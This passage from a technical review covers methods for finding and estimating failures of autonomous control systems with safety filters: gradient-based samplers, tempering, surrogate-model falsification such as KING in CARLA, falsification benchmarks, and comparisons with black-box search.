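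The end points of many searches also give a poor idea of which failures are likely. In a two-disturbance example from *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O’Kelly and colleagues, 2020), the failures fill two wide corners of the plane, but gradient descent moves all the starting points onto two thin lines. A search for the worst failure also favours extreme disturbances. A push of two standard deviations at each of 50 steps has a probability density $e^{-100}$ times that of no push. A push half as strong, which might also cause a crash, has a density about $10^{32}$ times that of the stronger push.

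### The failure distribution

Corso and colleagues distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely one and estimating the probability of failure. All three can be done by sampling from the failure distribution, which is the distribution of starting states and disturbances given that a failure occurs. Let $w$ now stand for everything the search can vary, and let $p(w)$ be its prior density in normal use. The failure distribution is $p(w)$ restricted to the runs that fail and rescaled to integrate to one. In the corridor, a wind above 3 has a probability of 0.135% and one below −4 has a probability of 0.003%, so about 98% of crashes are into the right wall.

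The restriction is a step from 0 to 1, with no gradient to follow. Samplers therefore replace it with a factor that falls gradually as the margin rises:

$$q(w) \propto p(w)\, e^{-\beta \max(0,\, m(w))}.$$

The prior keeps the samples plausible. Without it, a hurricane would count as much as a gust. The second factor equals 1 for every failure and shrinks with the distance to failure, at a rate set by $\beta$. For a safe run, the gradient of the logarithm is

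$$\nabla \log q = \nabla \log p - \beta \nabla m,$$

so one term pulls the sample towards normal conditions and the other towards a failure.

Sinha and colleagues use this factor. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) uses a bell curve instead. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) and its follow-up, *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024), also give more weight to severe failures. The table compares the four, taking the negative of the margin as the cost in the last two.

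| Method | Factor for a safe run | Factor after a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | $e^{-\beta m}$ | 1 |
| Delecki and colleagues | $e^{-m^2/(2\varepsilon)}$ | 1 |
| Dawson and Fan | $e^{-m}$ | grows without limit as severity rises |
| Dawson and colleagues | $e^{-m}$ | rises with severity, but never above 2.72 |

The bell curve is flat near the edge of the failure region, so the prior can keep samples just outside that region. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the most likely wind in the corridor is 2.73, which leaves a 27 cm gap to the wall. The tester therefore has to check every sample against the exact margin.

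### Langevin sampling

To sample from $q$, a Markov chain moves from one disturbance to the next in such a way that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its probability. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which Dawson and Fan use, repeats four steps:

1. Simulate the run with the current $w$ and compute $\nabla \log q(w)$ with a backward pass.
2. Propose $w' = w + \tau \nabla \log q(w) + \eta$, where $\tau$ is the step size and $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with variance $2\tau$ in each coordinate.
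3. Simulate the run with $w'$, compute its gradient, and calculate the acceptance probability
$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{q(w')\, r(w \mid w')}{q(w)\, r(w' \mid w)}\right\}, \qquad r(w' \mid w) = e^{-\|w' - w - \tau \nabla \log q(w)\|^2/(4\tau)}.$$
4. Move to $w'$ with that probability. Otherwise stay at $w$ and count it again.

The gradient step moves the chain towards likely failures, and the noise lets it escape shallow local minima. The ratio of the $r$ terms corrects for the gradient making some moves more likely to be proposed than their reverse.

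Suppose the drone's chain is at $w = 1$, with $\beta = 5$ and $\tau = 0.1$. The gradient is $-1 + 5 = 4$, so the chain drifts by 0.4. With noise of 0.2, it proposes $w = 1.6$ and is certain to accept. If a faulty backward pass flips the sign of the margin's gradient, the chain proposes $w = 0.6$ with the same noise. That point is farther from the wall, and the chain has only a 2% chance of accepting it. Without the accept step, the faulty gradient would move the chain to the middle of the corridor, where the drone is safest, and keep it there.

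The accept step uses the simulated margin rather than a prediction from the gradient, so a bad gradient wastes time on many rejected proposals but doesn't distort the chain's long-run distribution. This holds only if the gradient is a fixed function of $w$, so a tester who smooths the gradient with random perturbations should reuse the same perturbations throughout.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and tempering

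MALA changes direction at random after every step, which makes progress slow when a run has hundreds of disturbances. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) takes many steps between random changes of direction. It treats $-\log q$ as the height of a landscape and the current disturbance as a puck that slides over it without friction. The algorithm gives the puck a random momentum, follows it for many small steps with the gradient as the force, and proposes its final position. Exact motion would conserve the total energy, so the acceptance probability depends only on how much energy the numerical steps have added. Each small step requires a rollout and a backward pass. The No-U-Turn Sampler, a variant of HMC, stops when the path begins to turn back, so the tester doesn't have to choose the path's length.

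Neither method easily crosses between separate groups of failures, or modes. With $\beta = 10$, the density in the middle of the corridor is $5 \times 10^{-14}$ times that at the right wall. To cross, a MALA chain would have to jump many standard deviations, and the puck has less than a 1 in $10^{14}$ chance of getting enough momentum. The chain can therefore look settled at the right wall without ever finding the failures at the left wall.

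Dawson and Fan prove that MALA's convergence time grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, but their proof requires a smooth cost and a prior that curves more strongly than the cost. With a Gaussian prior, these conditions mean that $q$ has a single mode. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a search with several modes, and Dawson and Fan warn that chains may move slowly between them.

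Tempering makes these crossings possible by starting at $\beta = 0$, where the chain samples the prior, and raising $\beta$ in stages. The table shows this for the corridor.

| $\beta$ (per metre) | Share of samples that crash | Density in the middle relative to the peak | Total weight relative to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14% | 88% | – |
| 1 | 1.4% | 32% | 0.097 |
| 2 | 7.3% | 4% | 0.195 |
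| 5 | 41% | 0.0002% | 0.176 |
| 10 | 68% | $5 \times 10^{-12}$% | 0.607 |
| 50 | 93% | practically 0 | 0.730 |

At $\beta = 1$ the chains cross between modes freely, but at $\beta = 5$ they rarely do. Sinha and colleagues therefore resample at each stage, copying chains with a high weight under the new $\beta$ and dropping some of the others, which keeps the modes roughly in proportion. Resampling can still lose a rare mode. The left wall accounts for 2.3% of crashes, so 100 independent samples would miss it about one time in ten.

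Dawson and Fan sometimes finish with plain gradient descent, for example in the last 10 of 100 rounds. They found that this can noticeably improve the final cost without making the predicted failures less varied. However, the resulting samples no longer follow the failure distribution, so a tester can't judge risk from their frequencies.

### Measuring coverage

The number of failure modes found is the easiest measure of coverage to interpret, but it requires a rule for telling modes apart. A tester can simulate several disturbances on the straight line between two failures and count the failures as one mode if all of these runs also fail. This rule can count a single curved failure region as two modes. A tester can also use a clustering algorithm, but the number of clusters it finds depends partly on its settings.

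Distance avoids the need to define a mode. Delecki and colleagues lay a grid over the space of disturbances and compute

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \frac{\min(d_j, g)}{g},$$

where $n$ is the number of grid points, $g$ their spacing and $d_j$ the distance from point $j$ to the nearest failure found. Take grid points at −5, −4, 3, 4 and 5 in the corridor. Crashes at 3.1, 3.3 and 4.2 give $C = 0.38$, and adding one at −4.2 raises it to 0.58. A full grid quickly becomes impractical, since two points for each of 50 disturbances already make about $10^{15}$. With many disturbances, the tester has to measure distance on a few summary features, such as the time and place of the crash.

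Comparing the samples with the true failure distribution is the most demanding test, because it also checks whether each mode appears in the right proportion. It needs a reference set of failures, usually from a very long run of random sampling. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) makes this comparison using two scores, density and coverage. In their usual definitions, coverage is the share of reference failures with a sampled failure nearby, while density measures how closely the samples cluster where reference failures are common. If a filter fails only once in a billion runs, collecting a reference set is impractical.

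### A pendulum, a pedestrian and a lander

Delecki and colleagues tested HMC on three simulated systems:

- A neural network kept a pendulum upright against random torques for 50 time steps. A tilt of 0.5 rad counted as a failure, because the motor could no longer bring the pendulum back.
- A car controlled by a standard driving model approached a pedestrian at a crossing. The disturbances were errors in the car's sensors and changes in the pedestrian's motion.
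- A lunar lander with a neural controller had to touch down at no more than 6 m/s despite noisy sensors. Its failures formed several isolated modes, so a particle swarm chose the starting points for the chains.

They ran 10, 20 and 30 chains respectively, with 1,000 samples each. The baselines were random sampling (Monte Carlo) and particle Gibbs, a Markov chain method that uses no gradients.

| System | Method | Samples that failed | Coverage $C$ | Time (minutes) |
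|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | HMC | 98% | 0.75 | 22 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 0.02% | 0.0002 | 27 |
| | Monte Carlo | 0.3% | 0.024 | 2 |
| Pedestrian | HMC | 78% | 0.020 | 40 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 17% | 0.00001 | 40 |
| | Monte Carlo | 0.05% | $10^{-9}$ | 3 |
| Lander | HMC | 16% | 0.21 | 375 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 0.02% | 0.003 | 810 |
| | Monte Carlo | 0.003% | 0.00002 | 13 |

HMC found falls in both directions for the pendulum. It also found collisions caused mainly by the pedestrian's movements, which both baselines missed. In some of these, the pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped, so not every failure a sampler finds needs a repair.

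Delecki and colleagues report that HMC found failures 5–10 times faster than the baselines, but their figures are hard to reconcile. At the listed failure rate, 30,000 Monte Carlo runs of the lander would contain about one failure, yet the paper reports a mean and a spread for several. Successive HMC samples are also correlated, so HMC's failure rates overstate how many independent failures it found.

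The pendulum results suggest that HMC found the modes but sampled them in the wrong proportions. Random runs that fail are exact draws from the failure distribution, and their log-likelihood averaged −18.4, compared with −24.7 for HMC's failures. Falls in one direction averaged −28.1 and falls in the other averaged −17.4, so about two thirds of HMC's falls must have been in the less likely direction. This could happen if each chain stayed in the mode nearest its start. In the corridor, untempered chains started from the usual wind would put roughly 31% of crashes at the left wall instead of 2.3%.

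### Estimating how often failures occur

Tempering can also give the probability of failure. The last column of the corridor table shows the ratio by which the total weight of $q$, before rescaling, shrinks at each stage. Multiplying these ratios by the fraction of final samples that crash (93%) gives a crash probability of 0.00138. Each ratio is large enough to estimate from a modest number of samples, even when the final probability is tiny.

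Sinha and colleagues choose each new $\beta$ automatically so that no ratio gets too small. They estimate the ratio from the samples on both sides of the step, a technique called bridge sampling. At each stage, they first train an invertible neural network to map the samples to a standard Gaussian. This warping makes neighbouring distributions overlap more and helps HMC sample narrow, twisted failure regions. For a given accuracy, the computation required grows with the square of $\log p_{\text{fail}}$, where $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the failure probability, compared with $1/p_{\text{fail}}$ for random sampling.

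The table gives the mean squared relative error over ten trials with equal numbers of simulations. Multilevel splitting also works in stages, but it uses no gradients.

| Problem | Failure probability | Monte Carlo | Multilevel splitting | Bridge, no warping | Bridge with warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.18 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| Mountain car | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
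| Rocket 1 | $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Rocket 2 | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.087 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Racing controller 1 | about $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Racing controller 2 | about $9.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Without warping, the gradient method beat splitting on four problems and lost on two. With it, the method had the lowest error on all six, so much of the benefit came from the warping. (The racing simulator provides no gradients, so a fitted model supplied them.)

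The mountain car is an underpowered car that has to climb a hill. Other researchers had formally verified its neural controller for every starting position in a range, provided the car started at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed and found failures. A search like this can therefore be useful even after verification, to test conditions just outside the verified ones.

### From gradients to diffusion models

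Much of the later work does not use the simulator's gradients. The 2024 diffusion method trains a generative model on disturbance sequences, keeps the samples that come closest to failure, retrains on those and repeats. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies a generative model to collisions at a simulated intersection. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) conditions the model on the starting state so a planner can sample dangerous sensor errors for its current situation.

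In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial truck planner as another vehicle cut in front, adding noise to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing, in which a reinforcement-learning agent chooses the noise, caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, compared with 3.1% for a diffusion method. But the agent's failures were much alike, while the diffusion method's were more varied and far more likely under the noise model. A method can therefore cause failures often but find few distinct kinds. Of nine collisions from the diffusion method, Warner and colleagues classed five as planner failures and four as physically unavoidable.

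Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, keep the Markov chain but use random steps without gradients, starting from failures found by reinforcement learning. On a toy drone problem with a known failure probability of $9.9 \times 10^{-12}$, they estimated $8.6 \times 10^{-12}$ from about ten million simulations. None of these studies tests a learned safety filter or shows how a gradient-based sampler would have done on the same problem.

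### When the filter's gradient is zero over a whole region

In the earlier sensor example, the brakes were saturated, so the gradient was zero for any error below 5 cm, although an error of 50 cm caused a crash. On such a plateau, the violation factor is constant, so only the prior guides the sampler. Dawson and colleagues note that MALA becomes an ordinary random walk when the gradient is zero. A Gaussian prior still pulls the sampler, but towards zero error and away from the crash.

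The noise can still move the chain off the plateau, whereas plain gradient descent would stay there. If the sensor error has a standard deviation of 10 cm, 31% of draws from the prior exceed 5 cm, where the brakes ease off and the gradient returns. If the standard deviation is 1 cm, only about three draws in ten million exceed 5 cm. The sampler is then no better than random sampling, and it still has to compute the backward passes. Raising $\beta$ doesn't help, because it lowers the density by the same factor everywhere on the plateau. The acceptance rate can't be used to detect this either, because with small steps the chain accepts nearly every proposal there.

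A relaxed derivative of the filter would point towards larger sensor errors, but using it in MALA's proposals helps little. The accept step compares the true densities, so it cancels the drift from a false gradient even when that drift is helpful. It makes more sense to use the relaxed derivative in an ordinary search and start the chains from any failures it finds, as Lipkis and Agogino do with reinforcement learning.

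Tempering offers another way, because the intermediate distributions don't have to use the exact filter. The early stages could simulate a relaxed filter, whose margin does vary with the sensor error, and the last stage could use the real one. This would give the chains a gradient to follow without changing the final distribution, but nobody seems to have tried it on a safety filter yet.

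## Borrowing gradients from a simpler or learned model

Relaxed filters and smoothed contact are useful only if the tester can differentiate the simulator. Many simulators return nothing but the outcome of a run, and a manufacturer may supply its filter as a compiled program that hides the network inside. The tester can then take gradients from a surrogate model, a simpler or learned model that behaves roughly like the system under test. The search becomes a loop:

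1. Write down a surrogate, or train one on recorded runs of the original system.
2. Follow the surrogate's gradient to a starting state and disturbance sequence with a low margin.
3. Replay this candidate on the original system.
4. If the original system fails, report the failure. Otherwise use the new run to improve the surrogate and return to step 2.

Suppose a car brakes fully from 10 m/s, 27 m from a wall, and the surrogate brakes at 1.8 m/s² instead of the true 2. On a level road the surrogate needs 27.8 m to stop, so it predicts a crash. In the replay the car stops after 25 m, so the tester discards the candidate and uses the replay to correct the surrogate's braking rate. The corrected surrogate stops in time on a level road, so the search follows the gradient towards a steeper downhill slope. When the slope reduces braking by $w = 0.4$ m/s², the surrogate needs 31.25 m, and the replay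 confirms the crash.

### What the replay guarantees

Every reported failure is a run in which the original system failed, so a bad surrogate can't cause a false report. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, give three reasons why a predicted failure may not occur in the original system: the surrogate's time steps are too coarse, it learned the motion wrongly, or the smoothed requirement is too far from the exact one. Any of these errors wastes a replay. They also fix the length of the time steps in advance, because an optimiser that could choose them might stretch them until the surrogate failed. A replay confirms a failure only in the system it runs on, so a failure confirmed in a detailed simulator may not happen on the robot.

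The loop can still miss failures. Suppose the tester trains a surrogate of the earlier car, with $h = d - 0.20v^2$ and $\alpha = 1$, on runs that never exceed 2 m/s. At these speeds the filter never commands more braking than the brakes can deliver, so the data contain no sign of a brake limit. The surrogate may then predict that the car brakes as hard as the filter commands at any speed and never hits the wall, whereas the real car crashes at cruising speeds above about 6.9 m/s. A tester who replays only predicted crashes would have nothing to replay. The algorithm of Kötz and colleagues replays the optimiser's best candidate whatever the surrogate predicts, so it has a chance of finding such failures. Even with an accurate surrogate, a local search can stop too early or the budget can run out.

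Not every surrogate method uses gradients. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes the same loop with models from a standard system-identification toolbox. ARIsTEO, one such tool, runs a black-box search on its surrogate. Its developers intended it for systems where a single simulation can take hours. FReaK fits a model that is linear in a set of transformed variables, so an integer-programming solver can find the surrogate's worst run directly. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) also lists FlexiFal, which can use either a neural network or a decision tree, which has no useful gradient.

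### KING and the bicycle model

*KING*, by Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), uses a surrogate to look for collisions in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It tests neural driving policies that have no safety filter. The search controls the steering and acceleration of up to four other vehicles and tries to make one collide with the car the policy drives.

CARLA's physics engine provides no derivatives, so Hanselmann and colleagues replace it with a kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as one front wheel and one rear wheel and computes its next position, heading and speed from its steering and throttle. They take the model's parameters from earlier work that fitted it to CARLA's default car. The model doesn't include skidding, so their method can't find failures that depend on it.

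The other vehicles' actions affect their distance to the tested car directly, by moving those vehicles, and indirectly, by changing the policy's input and therefore how the tested car drives. KING's backward pass includes only the direct effect. It leaves out the policy and the rendering of its input, which saves time and allows tests with a camera simulation that has no derivatives. The forward pass still runs the policy at every step, so the policy's reactions influence each new rollout.

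The objective rewards a small distance between the tested car and the nearest other vehicle. Penalties keep the other vehicles on the road and away from each other, and a run counts as a success only if those vehicles break neither rule. Each rollout lasts 20 seconds at four steps per second, which gives 160 unknowns per vehicle. The main test used 80 routes, each tried with one, two and four other vehicles, and allowed each scenario 180 seconds on one graphics card. The policy's input was a bird's-eye map of the car's surroundings.

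The baselines were random search, Bayesian optimisation, SimBA (a random search that keeps improvements), CMA-ES (an evolutionary method) and Bandit-TD (which estimates gradients from finite differences). The table shows the share of scenarios in which each method found a collision, and the computing time it needed to find collisions in half of the scenarios.

| Method | 1 vehicle | 2 vehicles | 4 vehicles | All | Seconds to reach 50% |
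|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 62.5% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 9.7 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 63.8% | 68.8% | 63.8% | 65.0% | 14.3 |
| SimBA | 60.0% | 71.3% | 61.3% | 64.2% | 15.8 |
| CMA-ES | 67.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 68.3% | 8.2 |
| Bandit-TD | 37.5% | 30.0% | 21.3% | 29.6% | – |
| KING, full gradient | 81.3% | 76.3% | 80.0% | 79.2% | 14.1 |
| KING | 86.3% | 82.5% | 78.8% | 82.5% | 7.8 |

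KING found collisions in 198 of the 240 scenarios, and CMA-ES, the best baseline, found them in 164. The gradient helped most with four vehicles, where KING reached a 50% collision rate in 6.4 seconds and CMA-ES in 9.4. With one or two vehicles, CMA-ES reached that rate slightly faster but found fewer collisions in the end.

The full gradient did slightly worse because each iteration took about 70% longer. *Supplementary Material for KING* (2022) reports that the two versions did about equally well after the same number of iterations. The full gradient also sometimes exploded, so Hanselmann and colleagues had to clip it.

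This shortcut may work less well for a safety filter. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the omitted part of the gradient matters more as policies get better at avoiding collisions, and a working filter reacts strongly to danger. For the car approaching the wall, leaving out the filter's reaction to the state made the effect of extra speed look more than nine times too large.

Some of the collisions were unavoidable. A collision was kept only if a rule-based driver with access to information hidden from the policy could drive safely through the same traffic. With four vehicles, it could do so in about three quarters of the collision scenarios. The search also caused collisions in about 80% of scenarios for TransFuser, a policy that uses CARLA's simulated camera and laser scanner.

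Hanselmann and colleagues count these collisions in the bicycle-model simulation and don't report replaying them with CARLA's own physics. The collision rates therefore show how well the search works on the bicycle model, but not how many of the collisions would also happen with CARLA's physics.

The retraining experiment gives indirect evidence that the collisions are relevant to CARLA. Hanselmann and colleagues collected about 300 avoidable collision scenarios, held out a fifth, and trained the bird's-eye policy further on the rule-based driver's solutions to the rest. They then tested the policy on the held-out scenarios and on 82 routes through busy junctions in CARLA itself.

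| Data for further training | Collisions, held-out KING scenarios | Collisions, CARLA junctions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 100% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary driving only | 57.1% | 19.5% |
| KING scenarios only | 28.6% | 6.1% |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% |

The drop from 100% to 28.6% overstates the benefit. The other vehicles repeat fixed movements that the search had tuned to the old policy, so a small change in driving style can avoid a collision. Further training on ordinary driving alone lowered the rate to 57.1%. The junction results are more convincing, because KING didn't generate those scenarios and the cars moved under CARLA's physics. Training on both kinds of data more than halved the collisions there and gave the best overall driving score.

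### Learning a surrogate with modes

Where nobody has a suitable physical model, the tester can learn one. Kötz and colleagues train a neural ODE, a network that outputs the rate of change of the state, and can add any equations they already know. They then fit a short formula to the network so that a standard optimiser can use exact derivatives. They tested this on a neural controller that holds a magnet at a chosen height, with at most 10 runs of the original system per attempt. The method violated two requirements in every attempt, within four iterations, and a third in 6 of 10 attempts. (They did not count violations found when the optimiser had failed to converge. This keeps the comparison with other tools fair, but a tester should report those failures too.)

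A single smooth formula suits the magnet but not a system that switches between ways of moving. Kötz and Åkesson (2026), in *Learning Neural Hybrid Surrogates for Gradient-Based Falsification*, learn a separate neural ODE for each mode, along with the conditions for switching. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the original system with random inputs and cut each recording wherever the mode seems to change. The tester has to supply these times or detect them from the data.
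2. Train a network that assigns each piece to a mode, together with one neural ODE per mode. A penalty discourages the network from putting neighbouring pieces in the same mode.
3. Fit the switching conditions to the states at which the changes occurred, trying a flat boundary first and a curved one only if the flat one fits badly.
4. Minimise the smoothed requirement on the surrogate with L-BFGS.
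5. Run the result on the original system. If the requirement holds, add the run to the data and train again, using only the last five runs.

Since L-BFGS is a local method, the choice of starting input matters. Kötz and Åkesson simulate a batch of random inputs on the surrogate, divide each one's predicted robustness by its distance from the inputs already tried, and start from the input with the lowest result. They intend this to favour inputs that are both dangerous and new, but it does so only when the predicted robustness is positive. When it is negative, a larger distance brings the result closer to zero, so the rule favours inputs close to old ones.

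L-BFGS isn't always the best choice. In KING's scenarios with four vehicles, it found collisions in 65% of cases, while Adam, an ordinary gradient method, found them in 79%. L-BFGS needed several complete rollouts per iteration, and Hanselmann and colleagues found that it also got stuck in local minima.

### The chasing cars

Kötz and Åkesson tested their method on a benchmark from an annual competition for falsification tools. In the benchmark, five cars drive along a straight road with no safety filter. The search controls the first car's throttle and brake, which can change every 5 seconds for 100 seconds, so there are 40 unknowns. Each of the other four cars follows the one ahead by switching between keeping its distance, chasing and braking.

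The requirements below concern the gaps between cars, numbered from the front.

| Name | Requirement |
|---|---|
| CC1 | The gap between cars 4 and 5 never exceeds 40 |
| CC2 | From any moment in the first 70 s, the gap between cars 4 and 5 reaches 15 within 30 s |
| CC3 | At any moment in the first 80 s, either the gap between cars 1 and 2 stays at or below 20 for the next 20 s, or the gap between cars 4 and 5 reaches 40 in that time |
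| CC4 | From any moment in the first 65 s, a 5-second stretch with a gap of at least 8 between cars 4 and 5 begins within 30 s |
| CC5 | From any moment in the first 72 s, there is a time within 8 s when this holds: if the gap between cars 1 and 2 stays at 9 or more for 5 s, the gap between cars 4 and 5 stays at 9 or more from 5 to 20 s later |
| CCx | All four gaps stay above 7.5 for the first 50 s |

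Kötz and Åkesson made five attempts at each requirement and allowed 20 runs of the original system per attempt, to limit computing time. The competition allowed other tools up to 1,500 runs in each of ten attempts. The next table shows how many attempts found a violation and the mean number of runs they needed.

| Requirement | Kötz and Åkesson | Random inputs | ARIsTEO | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
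| CC1 | 5 of 5, 5.6 runs | 10 of 10, 16.4 | 10 of 10, 11.3 | 10 of 10, 3.0 |
| CC2 | 5 of 5, 6.6 runs | 10 of 10, 12.4 | 10 of 10, 10.5 | 10 of 10, 3.3 |
| CC3 | 5 of 5, 3.4 runs | 10 of 10, 19.6 | 10 of 10, 18.8 | 10 of 10, 2.6 |
| CC4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 1,350 |
| CC5 | 5 of 5, 10.6 runs | 10 of 10, 37.4 | 10 of 10, 29.1 | 10 of 10, 47.5 |
| CCx | 1 of 5, 19 runs | 6 of 10, 397 | 9 of 10, 610 | 7 of 10, 1,724 |

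The method needed fewer runs than any other tool on CC5, while FReaK needed fewer on CC1, CC2 and CC3. (A tool called NNFal averaged only 1.2 runs on CC1, but Khandait, Formica and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report*, explain that this leaves out the runs used to train its network.)

The four requirements that the method always violated are fairly easy to violate. If every random run has the same chance of success, 20 random runs would violate each requirement at least once with a probability between 42% and 81%. Random search would still have had only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in all 20 attempts, so the surrogate clearly saved runs.

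The budget was too small on CC4 and CCx. The single success on CCx came on the 19th run, and the tools that violated CC4 typically needed hundreds of runs or more. FReaK's mean for CCx is above the competition's limit, so that figure may be wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether the surrogate would have found these violations with more runs or kept pointing to the wrong inputs.

The benchmark is also flawed because the competition's model differs from the original design in some details. When Kötz and Åkesson tried a corrected version, all the requirements failed almost immediately, so the corrected version was too easy to be useful for comparing tools.

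### Gradients under a fixed mode sequence

The surrogate's gradient is valid only while the sequence of modes stays the same. Suppose a following car holds its speed until the gap ahead exceeds 20 m, then speeds up to close it. In one run the gap never exceeds 19.5 m, so the car never speeds up. A search for a collision tries to shrink the smallest gap, and in this mode following the gradient slows the leader throughout the run. But a crash may occur only if the leader first pulls ahead until the gap exceeds 20 m, the follower speeds up, and the leader then brakes. The gradient contains no information about the follower speeding up, and it points away from the input that would trigger it.

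L-BFGS can step into a different sequence by accident, but its curvature estimate then comes from motion in the previous sequence. Random starting inputs help because they begin in different sequences. Kötz and Åkesson suggest multiple shooting for each branch of transitions but haven't tested it.

Even when the sequence of switches stays the same, their times can change, and the backward pass has to account for this, as with the filter that switches to a backup controller. A change of sequence does less harm where the action stays continuous, as when the car's filter switches on. A learned surrogate may also smooth over a sudden switch, which makes the search easier but the predictions less accurate near the switch.

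### Replaying a candidate on the filter

A replay counts as evidence only if it runs the filter as the robot would. It should call the robot's own QP solver, with the same tolerances, iteration limit and fallback rule, because a learned copy or softened version of the filter may brake far less than the real one.

The replay also needs a smaller time step. A simple simulation that moves the car through each step at the speed it had when the step began overestimates its stopping distance. With steps of 0.25 s, a car braking at 2 m/s² from 10 m/s takes 26.25 m to stop, so it appears to hit a wall 26 m away. With steps of 0.01 s, it takes 25.05 m and stops in time. Only the physics should get finer steps. If the safety filter acts 50 times a second on the robot, the replay must still call it 50 times a second, because the delay between updates is part of the system under test.

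The replay should use unsmoothed contact. This is especially important if the surrogate leaves out contact, as a bicycle model leaves out skidding tyres, because the replay is then the first time those forces affect the candidate. The tester should also evaluate the exact requirement rather than a smoothed version. Kötz and Åkesson use a sharpness of 2, so if they evaluated CC1 at all of the benchmark's 10,001 sample times, the smoothed robustness could be up to 4.6 too low.

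Finally, the starting state and every disturbance must stay within the stated bounds at all times, not only at the points the optimiser chose. For example, if the search sets a slope disturbance to 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0 m/s² at equal intervals and the simulator fits a smooth cubic curve through these values, the disturbance peaks at 0.45 m/s², above the limit of 0.4. The competition's organisers check submissions similarly, with an independent checker described by Khandait and colleagues. It tests whether each input stays in range, whether it violates the requirement, and whether the reported robustness agrees with that verdict.

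## Speed and coverage compared with black-box search

Black-box search needs only the outcomes of rollouts, so it works with any simulator and any filter. Gradient-based search is therefore worth the extra work only if it finds failures sooner or finds failures that black-box search misses.

### Searching without gradients

Random sampling draws starting states and disturbances from their usual distribution and simulates each one. It doesn't use earlier results to choose new runs, but all the runs can go in parallel. If a fraction $p$ of runs fail, finding a failure takes $1/p$ runs on average.

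The cross-entropy method draws a batch of disturbances from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, keeps the tenth or so that came closest to failure, refits the distribution to those and draws again. With a single Gaussian, it finds one kind of failure quickly but tends to lose the others. In the earlier corridor, where the right wall is 3 m from the drone and the left wall 4 m, one update raises the share of draws that hit the right wall from 0.14% to about 12%. After that update, only about 1 draw in 20,000 hits the left wall, and further updates move the draws away from it.

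Evolution strategies also draw candidates, rank them and move towards the best. The best-known one, CMA-ES, adjusts the size and shape of the distribution it samples from based on which recent steps made progress, so it can follow a narrow valley that runs diagonally across the inputs. It uses only the ranking of the candidates, so the units of the margin don't affect the search.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the runs so far. The model predicts the margin for untried inputs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The next run tests an input where the predicted margin is low or the uncertainty is high. Choosing each run this carefully suits simulations that take minutes or hours. In the standard method, fitting time grows with the cube of the number of runs, and the model usually becomes unreliable with more than a few dozen input variables.

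### What a fair comparison holds equal

A gradient search can use fewer rollouts than a black-box search but take more time, because it also has to differentiate each run. Suppose a gradient search finds a crash after 100 rollouts and a black-box search finds one after 250. If simulating and differentiating a run takes three times as long as only simulating it, the gradient search takes as long as 300 black-box rollouts.

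Testers usually care about running time, but it depends on the programmer's skill and the hardware. A graphics card that can simulate 10,000 runs at once may fit far fewer if it has to record each one for a backward pass. For the earlier robot with 60 state variables, each recording took about 48 MB, so a 24 GB card holds about 500 recordings. The comparison of KING with black-box methods gave each method the same running time and graphics card, which is stricter than counting rollouts.

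For a fair comparison, the searches also need the same limits on starting states and disturbances, the same freedom to vary the disturbances over time, and similar tuning effort. The results should include how many different failures each search found.

### RADIUM with and without gradients

The broadest comparison comes from RADIUM, the sampling method that Dawson and colleagues published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2025. RADIUM looks for failures in order to repair them. It keeps one population of conditions that make the robot fail and another of adjusted policies, and updates both in rounds:

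1. Sample new policies, favouring those that stay close to the original policy and do well under the current failure conditions.
2. Sample new failure conditions against these policies, favouring conditions that are both likely and damaging.
3. Give failures more weight relative to the prior, and repeat.

The method alternates between search and repair because a repaired policy may pass every old failure case and still fail in ways that have not been searched for since the repair.

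Each sampling step can use either Langevin sampling or a random walk that proposes steps from noise alone. Comparing the two should mostly isolate the gradient's effect, but only the gradient version ends with plain gradient descent, which takes up 20 to 25 of the 50 rounds in the settings that Dawson and colleagues list for tasks without cameras.

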